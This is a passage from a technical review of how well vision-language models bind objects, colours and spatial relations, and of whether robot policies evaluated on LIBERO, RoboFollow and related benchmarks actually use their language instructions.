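The contrastive objective does not by itself prevent a model from learning left and right. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, trained a tiny contrastive model on "pictures" that were rows of ten pixels with one or two objects in them. It learned to tell "3 is on the left of 7" from "7 is on the left of 3", and could do the same for pairs of objects it had never seen together. Increasing the variety of objects helped most, while varying their positions made little difference.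 Their training data contain both orders of every pair, so a model that ignored order would keep being penalized, but web captions seldom come in such pairs.

### Which of the old failures are gone

Most VLMs in use today are generative. They process image and word tokens together in one transformer, as π0.5 does, so they don't have to reduce the comparison between image and text to a single similarity score. To test such a model on captions, researchers typically ask it whether the picture shows what the caption describes and use the probability of "yes" as the match score.

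These models do far better. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got a group score of 69.75 on Winoground and 91.08 on ColorSwap, whose captions exchange the colours of two objects. SigLIP-B16, a contrastive model, got 10.25 and 30.33 on the same tests. The problem of the cube and the sphere is therefore mostly solved for a large generative model, and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so current models probably do better. Open models are not far behind. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) reports 66.0 on Winoground for an open model helped by a parser that breaks each caption down into who does what to whom.

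Some small models now handle very simple scenes without trouble. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, showed models three coloured squares in a row or column and asked for the colour of the square next to a given one. Qwen2-VL-2B, with two billion parameters, made no mistakes, although the larger Pixtral-12B answered only 55% correctly. On composite photographs made from the What's Up benchmark, with two objects on either side of a third, Qwen2-VL-2B scored 66% and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B scored 88%.

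### How far to trust the scores

Zhu and colleagues argue that Winoground's group score makes models look worse than they are. Suppose a model gives these match scores:

| | Caption A | Caption B |
|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Picture B | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Each picture scores higher with its own caption than with the other one. But caption A scores higher with picture B than with picture A, so the model fails the puzzle. Zhu and colleagues would compare the totals, 0.65 for the correct pairings and 0.61 for the incorrect ones, and count this as a success. By their measure GPT-4.1 reaches 91.38, which they describe as the first result above the human score.

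That comparison is unfair to the humans because their score of 85.5 comes from the old measure, while random scores would pass the new one half the time. The crowd workers also saw only one picture and one caption at a time, and Thrush and colleagues expected much higher scores from people who saw both pictures and both captions together. The new measure is also a problem for robots because it relies on each caption belonging to exactly one of two pictures, and a robot has only one scene and one instruction.

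Some of the models' mistakes are excusable, because *Winoground* includes puzzles that are hard for reasons other than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the puzzles required complex reasoning and 12.5% contained unusual text, some of it barely grammatical.

ARO has the opposite fault, because some of its items are too easy. Anyone can guess that the horse is eating the grass without seeing the photograph. SugarCrepe, a later test, replaces implausible wrong captions with fluent ones. According to AIMS's *SugarCrepe* page, it has about 7,500 items in which the wrong caption adds, replaces or swaps an object, attribute or relation. Text-only models do no better than chance on it. ARO's flaw can't explain why BLIP chose the caption in which the grass eats the horse, since guessing from the text would have favored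 the right caption. But the flaw makes a high ARO score weak evidence that a model used the picture.

A good SugarCrepe score can mislead, because a model can improve on the benchmark while getting slightly worse at handling details together. In *Where Does Composition Break?*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on the same detail twice, once in a short sentence and once in a full caption. For example, a model might have to tell "there is a sofa" from "there is a chair", then make the same choice in a description of the entire living room. Recognition is the model's accuracy on the short sentences, and the integration gap is the share of that accuracy lost in the full caption. CE-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained with hard negatives, scored six points higher than the original on SugarCrepe. Its recognition was also higher, at 72.6% compared with 69.5%, but its integration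 gap was larger, at 3.7% compared with 2.3%.

Generative models had higher recognition and smaller gaps, but this doesn't show that they have solved binding. The wrong captions in this test always mention something that isn't in the picture, such as a chair where there is only a sofa, so a model that ignores word order could reject them. The test does measure the effect of length well. Accuracy fell in every family of models as captions got longer. Extra objects made it harder to check an object but had little effect on checking a relation, which got harder mainly when relations were added. A long instruction that names six dishes may therefore be riskier than an equally long one about a single mug.

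### What still goes wrong

The remaining failures are common in places where robots work. In a crowded scene, a model may recognise every object and colour but still assign a colour to the wrong object. *InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 524 pictures of three to six similar things in a row, such as cars, cups or people, and questions like "What color is the car to the right of the red car?" An answer counted as misbinding if it was wrong for the object in question but right for another one in the row. Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash did this on 5.79% of questions, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Plus on 9.31%, and five smaller open models on an average of 19.84%.

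Models are probably more likely to borrow a colour from an adjacent object than from one further away, but the effect isn't overwhelming. About 80% of the borrowed colours came from an adjacent object, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that neighbours compete inside the model. But most of their rows have only three objects, so the middle one is adjacent to both of the others. If models picked the wrong object at random, roughly 60% of the errors would still come from an adjacent object.

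Spatial questions, too, are harder in realistic scenes. *SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) has 1,400 questions about position, depth, orientation, size, navigation and three-dimensional shape. Its photographs contain 21 objects on average, more than half of them partly hidden. With four answers to choose from, people scored 87.57% and the best model, the open InternVL3.5-72B, scored 54.93%. When they had to answer in their own words, people scored 64.93% and the best model, GPT-5-mini, scored 40.93%. People missed about a third of these open-ended questions, so some of the questions must be unclear or the marking strict, which makes the multiple-choice gap easier to interpret. None of the models is from the current generation.

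Newer models may be improving more slowly on spatial questions than on other tasks. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) gives Gemini 2.5 Pro 59.1% on recognising things in pictures and 42.1% on spatial questions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 75.4% and 47.1%, gains of about 16 and 5 points.

What's Up always uses the viewer's left and right, and Kamath and colleagues point out that captions on the web follow no convention. A VLM could therefore label all their photographs correctly and still put the mug on the wrong side for a speaker across the table. To choose the correct side, it would have to locate the speaker, infer that they meant their own left, and work out where that is in the camera image. SpatiaLab comes closer to testing this, since about one in six of its questions involves mental rotation. GPT-5-mini scored 60.4% on its orientation questions.

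Gandhi and colleagues list negation among the documented weaknesses of VLMs, which the word-counting model could help explain. The caption "a mug without a handle" contains the word "handle", so under that model it would match a mug with a handle better than one without.

Models do better on some of this when they reason in writing before answering. In *DEPICT* (2026), reasoning raised Qwen3.5-27B's Winoground group score by up to 5.5 points. Without it, the model more often rejected both captions for a picture, so both scores were near zero and comparing them was unreliable. Reasoning didn't improve results on NegBench, a test with negated captions. But it had pushed scores towards 0 or 1 and produced ties, so we can't tell from this result whether it helps a model understand "without".

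A five-point gain is useful but small next to the sixteen-point gap between GPT-4.1 and the crowd workers. Cui and colleagues found that reasoning made one small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, more accurate on spatial questions and another, Gemma-3-4b, less accurate. Xu and colleagues had models list each object with its colour before answering, which also helped only some of them. Larger models may well gain more from reasoning, but these results don't suggest that it removes most of the deficit.

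### Where the spatial information is

Cui and colleagues also looked inside five open VLMs, with two to twelve billion parameters, to find out how they track what is where. The vision encoder could work out the layout when it produces the image tokens, or the language model could do so when it processes those tokens with the words.

Probes trained on the tokens leaving the vision encoder identified almost perfectly whether an object was first, second or third in the row. They also worked on patches of empty background. The tokens above and below the left-hand square encoded "left", so each object sat in a vertical strip of tokens that all encoded its position.

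A probe can find information that a network never uses, so they then tested whether changing the position information changed the answer. They took the tokens for the left and right squares from a second picture and swapped them into the first, so that the colours stayed the same and only the position information changed. Swapping just the tokens that covered the squares rarely affected the answer. When they swapped the whole strips, including the background, the model named the square on the other side. So the models were using the position information, and most of it was in tokens outside the squares.

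The language model can also supply some position information. When Cui and colleagues removed this information from the image tokens, accuracy dropped sharply but stayed above chance, because the language model's middle layers partly rebuilt the order. Normally, though, the position information from the vision encoder dominates.

This suggests a way to correct mistakes. They strengthened the position signal in all the image tokens, without telling the model where the objects were or which relation the question was about. On photographs of everyday scenes, this corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors and 40.2% of Gemma-3-4b's, compared with 13.1% and 9.6% for random changes of the same kind. They chose the strength separately for each picture, which inflates these figures, but they report that the gains persist when they choose it on other pictures. So in many of these cases, the model had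 represented the layout correctly but too weakly to determine the answer.

Models may fail differently on questions that take several steps, such as which piece of furniture is to the right of the white refrigerator. In *How Do VLMs Fail?*, Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026) erased the information specific to one object from a model's internal activity and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. When a question depended mainly on locating an object, the drop was larger in cases the model had originally got right. For relational questions, the drop was larger in cases it had got wrong, averaging 1.12 compared with 0.89 in cases it had got right. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model finds the object but then keeps focusing on it when it should be working out the relation.

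If that is right, better object detection won't fix these errors, but the evidence is weak. The difference is only 0.17 standard deviations, comes from a single model with three billion parameters, and did not appear in a second model, LLaVA-1.5. The experiment also tracked the correct answer even where the model had given another one, so it didn't directly measure what the wrong answer depended on. Part of the difference may come from using logarithms, because an answer with a probability of 99% can lose much more support than one at 27% before its log probability changes much. That can't be the whole explanation, because it should have affected the questions about locating objects in the same way.

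### From pictures to actions

These scores are most informative about a system in which a VLM picks the target and other components carry out the movement, like the program that called `find("red mug")`. If the VLM misbinds as often as Gemini-3.5-Flash did in Xu and colleagues' crowded rows, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong object in twenty picks is about 70%. The chance would be close to zero on a table with a single mug, so the score has to be measured in scenes like those where the robot will work.

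A high score is much weaker evidence about a policy that produces movements directly. Further training on robot demonstrations changes the VLM's weights, and its spatial abilities may be lost. Even if they remain, the policy may not use them, just as GR00T N1.7 made little use of what it represented about the requested object. Only tests in which a robot has to act on different relations in the same scene can show whether the policy uses these abilities.

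Picture tests can also underestimate how well an agent will do in practice. They allow one look from one angle, whereas a robot can move its camera and a program can crop the image. In several of Xu and colleagues' examples, a model that had given a neighbouring object's colour instead of the target's answered correctly once it saw the target by itself.

All of these tests measure whether a VLM can tell if a description fits a picture, but carrying out an instruction can take more than making its literal description true. Suppose a robot is told to put a mug to the left of a plate and leaves it on the floor, to the plate's left. A VLM that accepts "the mug is to the left of the plate" is correct, but if it also decides whether the robot has finished, or scores the attempt for training, it will count the mug on the floor as a success.

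## Does a robot that completes a task do so because of the instruction?

Researchers usually test a robot policy by giving it an instruction and counting how often it completes the task. The most common benchmark is LIBERO, in which a simulated arm moves groceries, bowls and bottles around a tabletop. Most papers report results on four suites of ten tasks each. LIBERO-Spatial varies the arrangement of the objects, LIBERO-Object varies which object to fetch, LIBERO-Goal keeps the scene fixed and varies the goal, and LIBERO-Long has longer tasks. There is little room left for improvement, since π0.5 averages 96.9% and OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned with a better method, averages 97.1%.

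In 2025, two groups changed the instructions given to these policies and found that the arm often did the same thing as before. The policies had appeared to follow instructions very well because the arm did what the original sentences described.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "xxx" or a string of random letters, and the arm still made almost the same movement. When they kept the original instruction but put a can of alphabet soup where the dressing had been, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, it closed its gripper on air. They also note that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from shifts in the objects' positions that are too small to notice.

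In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied seven aspects of the LIBERO benchmark, including the camera angle, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. Rewording the instruction lowered the success rates of ten policies by an average of 25.3 points, the second smallest drop of the seven. Moving the camera did much more harm, lowering π0's success rate from 94.2% to 15.8%. To find out why wording mattered so little, they gave the policies a blank instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on LIBERO-Object. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task.

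These results make the language scores on LIBERO-Plus hard to interpret. That part of the benchmark only rewords the task, so the correct behaviour stays the same and a policy that ignores the words isn't penalised. The scores have kept rising. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2% on the reworded instructions and 87.8% on the whole benchmark. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 83.86% on the reworded instructions for another policy, but warns that this doesn't show the policy understands every variation in language. Either policy may understand paraphrases well, or it may be one that would complete the same task if the instruction were replaced with "xxx".

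### A robot that has never received an instruction

Removing the instruction from a trained policy shows how much that policy relies on it. To find out how much a benchmark requires instructions, researchers can train a policy without them. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this before proposing a training method to strengthen the influence of instructions. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, the policy trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time. The same design with instructions succeeded 47.8% of the time, an improvement of about three percentage points.

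On three LIBERO suites, the policy without instructions did almost as well as the normal one. On LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share a scene, it scored only 9.8%, compared with 97.4% for the normal policy.

Lian and colleagues' third experiment used two large collections of real robot demonstrations, BridgeData V2 and Fractal. Training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these losses comparable and conclude that the task can be inferred from the scene even in varied data. That conclusion seems too strong, since the loss was more than 50% higher without instructions. When they tested the policies in SimplerEnv, a simulator of similar tasks, the one without instructions almost never succeeded, while their ordinary model of the same kind succeeded 55.2% of the time. Instructions seem to have mattered much more in this data than in RoboCasa or most of LIBERO.

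### Scene entropy

The number of tasks that share a scene explains most of these results. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*, measure it with scene entropy, which is how uncertain the task remains, in bits, once the scene is known:

*H* = −Σₛ *p*(*s*) Σₜ *p*(*t* | *s*) log₂ *p*(*t* | *s*)

Here *p*(*s*) is the share of training demonstrations that start from scene *s*, and *p*(*t* | *s*) is the share of those that carry out task *t*. Different wordings of the same task count as one task. The measure is a practical version of *H*(*i* | *o*), the upper limit on how much an instruction can reduce the imitation loss.

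If every task has the same number of demonstrations, a scene with *K*ₛ tasks has an entropy of log₂ *K*ₛ, and we can average over scenes, weighting each by its share of the tasks. The RoboFollow benchmark has 75 training tasks in six groups that share a starting scene. Four groups have 16 tasks, one has 7 and one has 4:

(64/75) × log₂ 16 + (7/75) × log₂ 7 + (4/75) × log₂ 4 = 3.413 + 0.262 + 0.107 = 3.782 bits

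The same calculation for LIBERO gives 0 bits for Spatial and Object, 3.322 for Goal and 0.200 for Long, an average of 0.880.

A policy given no instruction can at best learn one task per scene perfectly and fail the others, so its success rate is at most the number of scenes divided by the number of tasks. That limit is 100% for Spatial and Object, which each have ten scenes for ten tasks, and 10% for Goal, which has one scene for ten tasks. Long's entropy of 0.2 bits means that two of its ten tasks share a scene, so its limit is 90%.

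The measured scores are close to these limits. The last two columns of the table come from *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested policies trained with instructions after removing the instruction.

| Suite | Scene entropy (bits) | Limit without instructions | Policy of Lian and colleagues, never given instructions | OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed | π0.5, instruction removed |
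|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0 | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 56.6% |
| Spatial | 0 | 100% | 90.2% | 83.2% | 68.2% |
| Long | 0.200 | 90% | 86.0% | 85.0% | 71.6% |
| Goal | 3.322 | 10% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 10.2% |

Fei and colleagues reported that a blank instruction seriously hurt OpenVLA-OFT's performance only in LIBERO-Long. The table instead shows the damage in LIBERO-Goal, as expected from the entropy, and a later study of instructions in several languages is consistent with the table.

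Without the instruction, a policy can score at most 75% averaged over the four suites. So only about 22 points of π0.5's 96.9% require the instruction, and nearly all of those come from LIBERO-Goal. In a scene with only one task, success doesn't show whether a policy followed the instruction or used a scene shortcut, which means doing the scene's usual task whatever the instruction says.

High scene entropy forces a policy to use the instruction, but the policy can still memorise which sentence goes with which task without understanding the words. Experimenters have to test it on instructions it wasn't trained on to find out what it has learned from the words.

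### Asking for something else in the same scene

Fang and colleagues built an instruction-swap test called LIBERO-CF (for "counterfactual"). Its 50 tasks use LIBERO's layouts but ask for something that the demonstrations in that scene did not show, such as moving an object that had always been part of the background. Some tasks involve objects that were absent from the fine-tuning data. The researchers recorded whether the gripper touched the named object and whether the robot finished the requested task. They also recorded how often it instead touched the object from the demonstrations and finished the demonstrated task.

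| Policy | Touched the named object | Completed the requested task | Touched the old object | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

π0.5 did the old task more than four times as often as the one it was asked to do. These are mostly wrong-object failures, and the arm carried many of them through to the end without any trouble.

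The policies seem to reach for the old object even when the instruction names another. When Fang and colleagues removed the old object from the 15 spatial scenes and kept the instructions the same, the policies touched the named object in 64.4% of attempts, up from 39.0%, and average success rose from 20% to 40%. Some of the extra touches could be accidental, because fewer objects were left to touch. But completing a task by accident is harder, so the policies must already have been able to do some of these tasks.

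In the spatial scenes, the policies with higher LIBERO scores touched the named object less often: π0 did so 70.9% of the time, π0.5 39.3% and OpenVLA-OFT 6.8%. π0's score also fell the most when the instruction was missing, to an average of 18.5% on the ordinary tasks. Three policies are too few to establish a trend, but if the scene alone identifies the task in the training data, a policy that fits that data more closely may rely less on the instruction.

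Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, separated the parts of the instruction. They kept LIBERO's starting scenes exactly as they were and wrote 59 new tasks for them, then ran π0.5 twenty times on each of these and on the 40 original tasks. It succeeded in 93.8% of attempts at the original tasks and 21.4% of attempts at the new ones. What they had changed made a large difference:

| Change to the instruction | New tasks | Success |
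|---|---|---|
| A different kind of object | 38 | 29.3% |
| A different destination | 13 | 0% |
| A spatial description that picks out another object of the same kind | 5 | 11.0% |
| A different action, such as opening a drawer | 3 | 31.7% |

π0.5 failed all 260 attempts when the instruction changed the destination, for instance by asking it to put the bowl on the stove instead of on the plate. Its average success rate with new objects is less informative, because success ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the task. Hou and Zhao think π0.5 did well where the new instruction resembled one from training.

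π0.5 may have failed some of the new tasks because it had never practised the movements, rather than because it ignored or misunderstood the instructions. Hou and Zhao checked in the simulator that each task was physically possible, but a policy that learned to put bowls on plates by copying movements may not be able to put one on a stove, however well it understands the word "stove". When they trained π0.5 on one of the new tasks alone, its success rate rose from 3.75% to 90%, which fits either explanation. A better test would require only movements that the policy has already learned.

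### RoboFollow

Guo and colleagues designed RoboFollow with this problem in mind. It uses a simulated two-armed robot and simple objects such as blocks, balls and bowls. The training data contains 50 demonstrations for each of the 75 tasks and includes every movement that the tests require.

The tasks belong to four families. One uses spatial relations to distinguish blocks that look alike, as in "the block to the right of the red ball". Another combines colour, size and shape with actions such as pushing and stacking. The third specifies how to carry an object, including what it should pass over and which way it should face at the end. The last uses simple logic: "first A, then B", "not A" and "if A then B, otherwise C".

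Each family has four test levels. L0 uses the scene and instruction from training. L1 keeps the instruction but swaps the positions of objects. If the red ball and the green ball swap places, "the block to the right of the red ball" refers to a different block. L2 keeps the scene but uses a new phrase. The same block might be described as "the block to the left of the red cylinder", when training included both "left" and "red cylinder" but never the two together. L3 changes both the scene and the phrase.

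Guo and colleagues score intent and execution separately. The intent score measures whether the robot goes for the right object, relation, waypoint or branch of a conditional, even if it then fumbles. The execution score measures whether it physically completes that part of the task. A fifth of the total depends on the robot stopping when it has finished.

They fine-tuned nine policies, seven VLAs and two WAMs, on all 3,750 demonstrations. π0.5 had the highest average, with these intent scores:

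| Family | L0: as in training | L1: objects moved | L2: new phrase | L3: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 99.1% | 45.5% | 58.0% | 44.9% |
| Attributes and actions | 100.0% | 77.5% | 32.4% | 34.2% |
| Waypoints and orientation | 85.0% | 66.9% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Order, negation and conditionals | 84.1% | 34.0% | 33.6% | 22.9% |

Failed grasps explain very little of the drop in the first row. With the objects moved, π0.5's execution score was 43.8%, less than two points below its intent score, so when it chose the right block, it nearly always picked it up.

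On the same test, six of the nine policies had an intent score of exactly zero, including π0, which had scored 98.2% at L0. A policy that chose at random would sometimes be right, so these six were probably going somewhere specific, most likely to where the named block stood in training. This is an instruction shortcut, in which the policy maps the instruction to the object's position in training instead of finding the object in the current image. π0.5 made the same error when Zhang and colleagues swapped the objects' positions.

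Attributes produced the opposite pattern. π0.5 performed fairly well when coloured objects moved, but recombining familiar words cut its intent score to about a third. For example, an object called "the rightmost cube" in the training instructions is called "the red cube" in the test. The cube is in the same place and every word in the new phrase appeared in training, so a policy that had learned what "red" and "cube" mean should have no difficulty.

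At L2, the waypoint tasks change "avoid passing over the red slab" to "pass over the green slab", which describes the same route under the benchmark's rules, and they also reword the desired orientation. None of the nine policies completed more than 2% of these tasks, and π0.5 fell from 81.3% with the original wording to zero. Most of the intent scores were higher, near 30%, perhaps because the policies picked up the correct slab and then failed later in the task. This test is a little harder than the others, since a policy has to infer that there are only two routes.

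Guo and colleagues score negation, conditionals and instructions about order together as one logical family, so we can't tell whether negation or conditionals caused more trouble. In one L1 test, the instruction depends on whether a bowl contains a cube, and removing the cube should make the robot carry out the "otherwise" part. π0.5's overall intent score at this level was 34.0%, so it often failed to adjust to the new scene.

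### When "red" means "down"

A policy can learn a shortcut that ties a word in the instruction to a movement or to a place. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (April 2026) tested this with a red object and a blue object, one above the other from the robot's point of view. During training, the instruction "red" was paired with a downward movement. In the test, the red object was at the top. The policies had already seen both objects in both places, so the test required no new movement. They also had to follow "top" and "bottom" in the other arrangement. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

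| Policy | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

GR00T N1.6, an earlier model in NVIDIA's series, took the wrong object 95% of the time when the instruction gave a colour. The colour word must have affected its choice, because otherwise it would have been right about half the time. It had apparently learned that "red" means moving down. Being-H0.5, from the company BeingBeyond, tended to take the upper object, so it did well on "red" only because the red object was the upper one. π0.5 was closer to chance and often stopped moving, possibly because the word and the image prompted opposite movements that cancelled out.

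Being-H0.5 would have looked excellent if the test had included only "red", and GR00T N1.6 would have looked excellent if it had included only "top" and "bottom". Testers need several instructions per scene to distinguish understanding from a habit that happens to produce the right action.

The same work found a similar pattern in longer tasks. The policies learned to pack a burger and then fries, and to pack a burger and then a drink. When instructed to pack fries and then a drink, π0.5 succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 60% and 45% on the two sequences it had learned. The policies tended to reach for the burger first, as in every demonstration. Zhou and colleagues saw something similar in LIBERO, where a policy could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both.

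### Other languages and stray remarks

Another way to test what a policy has learned from words is to change them without changing the task. *When Does Language Matter?* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2026) translated LIBERO's instructions into nine languages and tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. Average success fell by roughly 30 to 50%. Like the average LIBERO score, this figure combines very different suites. In Spanish, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell by less than one percentage point on LIBERO-Object but by 86.7 points on LIBERO-Goal. For π0.5, success on LIBERO-Goal was between 11% and 17% in every language except English, not far above the 10% that a policy could get with no instruction.

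*Beyond English* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly compared giving policies Chinese instructions with giving them none. Chinese instructions lowered performance by an average of 28.6 points for OpenVLA-OFT and 39.6 for π0.5. Having no instruction lowered it by 27.5 and 43.5 points, respectively. These two policies, which build on VLMs trained mainly on English, did about as badly with Chinese instructions as with none.

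Policies built on Alibaba's Qwen-VL models, which learned from a great deal of Chinese, did much better. One of them lost only 3 points on LIBERO-Goal in Chinese, compared with 78 in French and 90.5 with no instruction. This is some of the best evidence that a policy can use what its VLM learned about meaning. The policy was trained mainly on English instructions, so it must have inherited a link between Chinese sentences and their English equivalents, rather than simply memorising which movement goes with each Chinese sentence. However, the link only has to be good enough to pick one task out of ten, and it didn't help with French.

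Dong and colleagues also measured when the instruction matters during a movement by comparing, at each step, how sensitive the predicted action was to the instruction tokens and to the image tokens. Sensitivity to the instruction was concentrated in a few parts of the movement. These tended to be the parts where translating the instruction changed the policy's internal activity most. This fits the argument that an instruction is useful mainly while the target is still unclear from the images.

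People also say things to a robot that aren't instructions. *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa* (Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding irrelevant remarks before or after the command. Some were random, such as "nostalgia strikes after dinner", and others resembled commands or mentioned objects in the scene, such as "the bowl is in the basket". On LIBERO-Goal, π0 succeeded 91.5% of the time with the plain command, 77.9% with a short random remark, 55.6% with a remark about where something was, and 44.8% with a random remark of seven to ten words. On LIBERO-Object, where the task can be inferred from the scene, π0 succeeded at least 84% of the time with every type of remark.

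When people rephrased the commands in their own words, success typically fell by about 20%. The paraphrases used more varied vocabulary and often added "please" or "could you". A smaller policy, UniAct, fell from 86.5% to 44.6% on LIBERO-Object, even though a policy can master that suite with no instruction at all. Unfamiliar text can therefore disrupt a policy's movement even when the policy doesn't need the text to identify the task.

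A policy that follows instructions should change its behavior when the meaning of an instruction changes, but not when only the wording does. π0 did nearly the opposite in two tests. When LIBERO-CF instructions asked for a new task, it completed the old one nearly five times as often as the new one. On LIBERO-Goal, a remark about a bowl that left the task unchanged made it fail more than a third of the tasks it could otherwise do.

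### How far the results generalise

Nearly all of these experiments test policies after fine-tuning on a small, repetitive set of demonstrations. The same VLM or robot model might follow instructions better before fine-tuning, or after fine-tuning on better data. This matters especially for LIBERO, because researchers often tune policies specifically to that benchmark. One policy in the April study scored 97.4% without the usual pretraining stage, so LIBERO scores are a poor measure of what pretraining contributes.

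Guo and colleagues tested whether more fine-tuning data would help π0.5 on the colour and shape tasks. Doubling the demonstrations from 25 to 50 per task raised the intent score for new phrases from 33.5% to 37.8%. Using five wordings per instruction instead of one raised the score from 72.8% to 79.0% when objects moved, but had no consistent effect on new phrases. Neither change came close to closing the gap with L0.

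I think the most important limitation is that the layout of the objects didn't vary during training. In RoboFollow's demonstrations of spatial relations, the objects stay within a centimetre or two of their usual positions, so "the block to the right of the red ball" always refers to the same spot on the table. A policy can memorise that spot without raising its training loss. High scene entropy raises the loss of a policy that ignores the words, but not of one that ignores where the objects are. The zeros at L1 therefore show that these policies don't learn the right rule from such data. They leave open whether the policies could learn it from demonstrations with more varied layouts. Guo and colleagues mention that Physical Intelligence reports better instruction following for its newer π0.7, which learned from more diverse data. None of the experiments here included that model, GR00T 2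 or Gemini Robotics 2.5.

The use of simulation is a smaller worry, because the same failures occur on real robots, although the evidence is thin. Guo and colleagues ran π0.5 on a real arm with eight instructions from training and eight new ones about the same objects. It succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with the familiar instructions and 6 of 40 with the new ones. The two sets weren't matched for difficulty, but the new set contained fewer stacking tasks, which were harder. On picking-up tasks alone, it succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts with the familiar instructions and 6 of 30 with the new ones. The April study also fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 demonstrations with a small real arm. When someone moved the target to an unfamiliar place, the arm still reached for a position from its training.

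These policies can still respond to language. When Guo and colleagues gave π0.5 an empty instruction on RoboFollow, its intent score on the familiar spatial tasks fell from 99.1% to 16.0%. It completed 6.3% of them, close to the 6.25% expected from picking one of the scene's 16 tasks at random. On LIBERO, by contrast, π0.5 had completed more than half the tasks without an instruction. An empty instruction is an unusual input and might have disrupted the policy in other ways, but the near-chance result on RoboFollow suggests that π0.5 could still move competently and lacked only the information to choose the right task. It had trained in scenes with many possible tasks, where the instruction was necessary, and had learned to depend on it.

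## Where inside the policy do the words lose their influence, and can it be restored?

When a scene doesn't determine the task, a policy has to use the instruction, but it may use the words only to recall a place where it once found something. To correct this, engineers need to know how the network processes the words. Jiang et al. and Zhang et al. both examined the internals of policies that take the wrong object. The mistakes look similar from outside but seem to arise at different points in different models, and a remedy for one model can make another worse.

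### Naming a different object

Jiang and colleagues ran a simple instruction-swap test. Every instruction has the form "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket", and only the name of the object to pick up changes. Each of the ten LIBERO-Object scenes contains six objects, which allows five swaps per scene. All the objects are visible and within reach, and the policies had been trained to pick up each of them, though not necessarily from the same spot.

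The experiments covered two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two WAMs, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. The VLAs also ran on a real arm, with six objects in six layouts. Each trial was scored on which object the arm clearly went for and whether it finished the job.

| Setting | Policy | Went for the named object | Completed the requested task | Went for the original target | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
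| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

The real-robot results are so close to the simulated ones that the simulator can hardly be the cause.

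All of these policies respond to language to some extent. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowers π0.5's success on the original LIBERO-Object tasks to about 65%. But when Jiang and colleagues kept the sentence and replaced only its nouns, as in "pick up the volcano and place it in the trophy", the policy still succeeded 96.6% of the time. On these tasks, π0.5 depends much more on the sentence's familiar structure than on the objects it names. Random nouns had a larger effect on LIBERO-Goal, where the scene alone doesn't determine the task, and cut π0.5's success from 98.0% to 81.5%.

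### What the probes and the attention figures can show

Jiang and colleagues found that a linear probe could almost always identify the requested object from the activity of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 at the instruction tokens, both before and after the policies' fine-tuning. To check whether the object's name gets lost inside the network, they averaged this activity over the instruction tokens at each layer and trained the probe to identify the object named. They used 60 combinations of scene and object in simulation and 36 on the real robot, and tested the probes on combinations held back from training.

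That rules out one explanation, but the result is modest. The instructions differ only in the object's name, and the probe reads the tokens that spell out that name, so it would succeed even if the network merely carried the word "milk" from layer to layer without connecting it to the carton on the table. Jiang and colleagues say that the probe does not establish that the policy uses the information or has found the right object in the image. More surprisingly, a second set of probes identified the scene from the same instruction tokens. The words don't mention the scene, so that information must have come from the images.

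To see whether the new name reaches the movement, the researchers used a method they call an action lens. Each step of flow matching passes through many layers, and normally only the last layer's output shapes the movement. The action lens applies the same final conversion to the activity at every earlier layer *l* and step *s*, which gives a rough draft *â* of the movement at that point. They computed the drafts under the original instruction and under a changed one, with the same images and the same starting noise, and measured how far apart they were:

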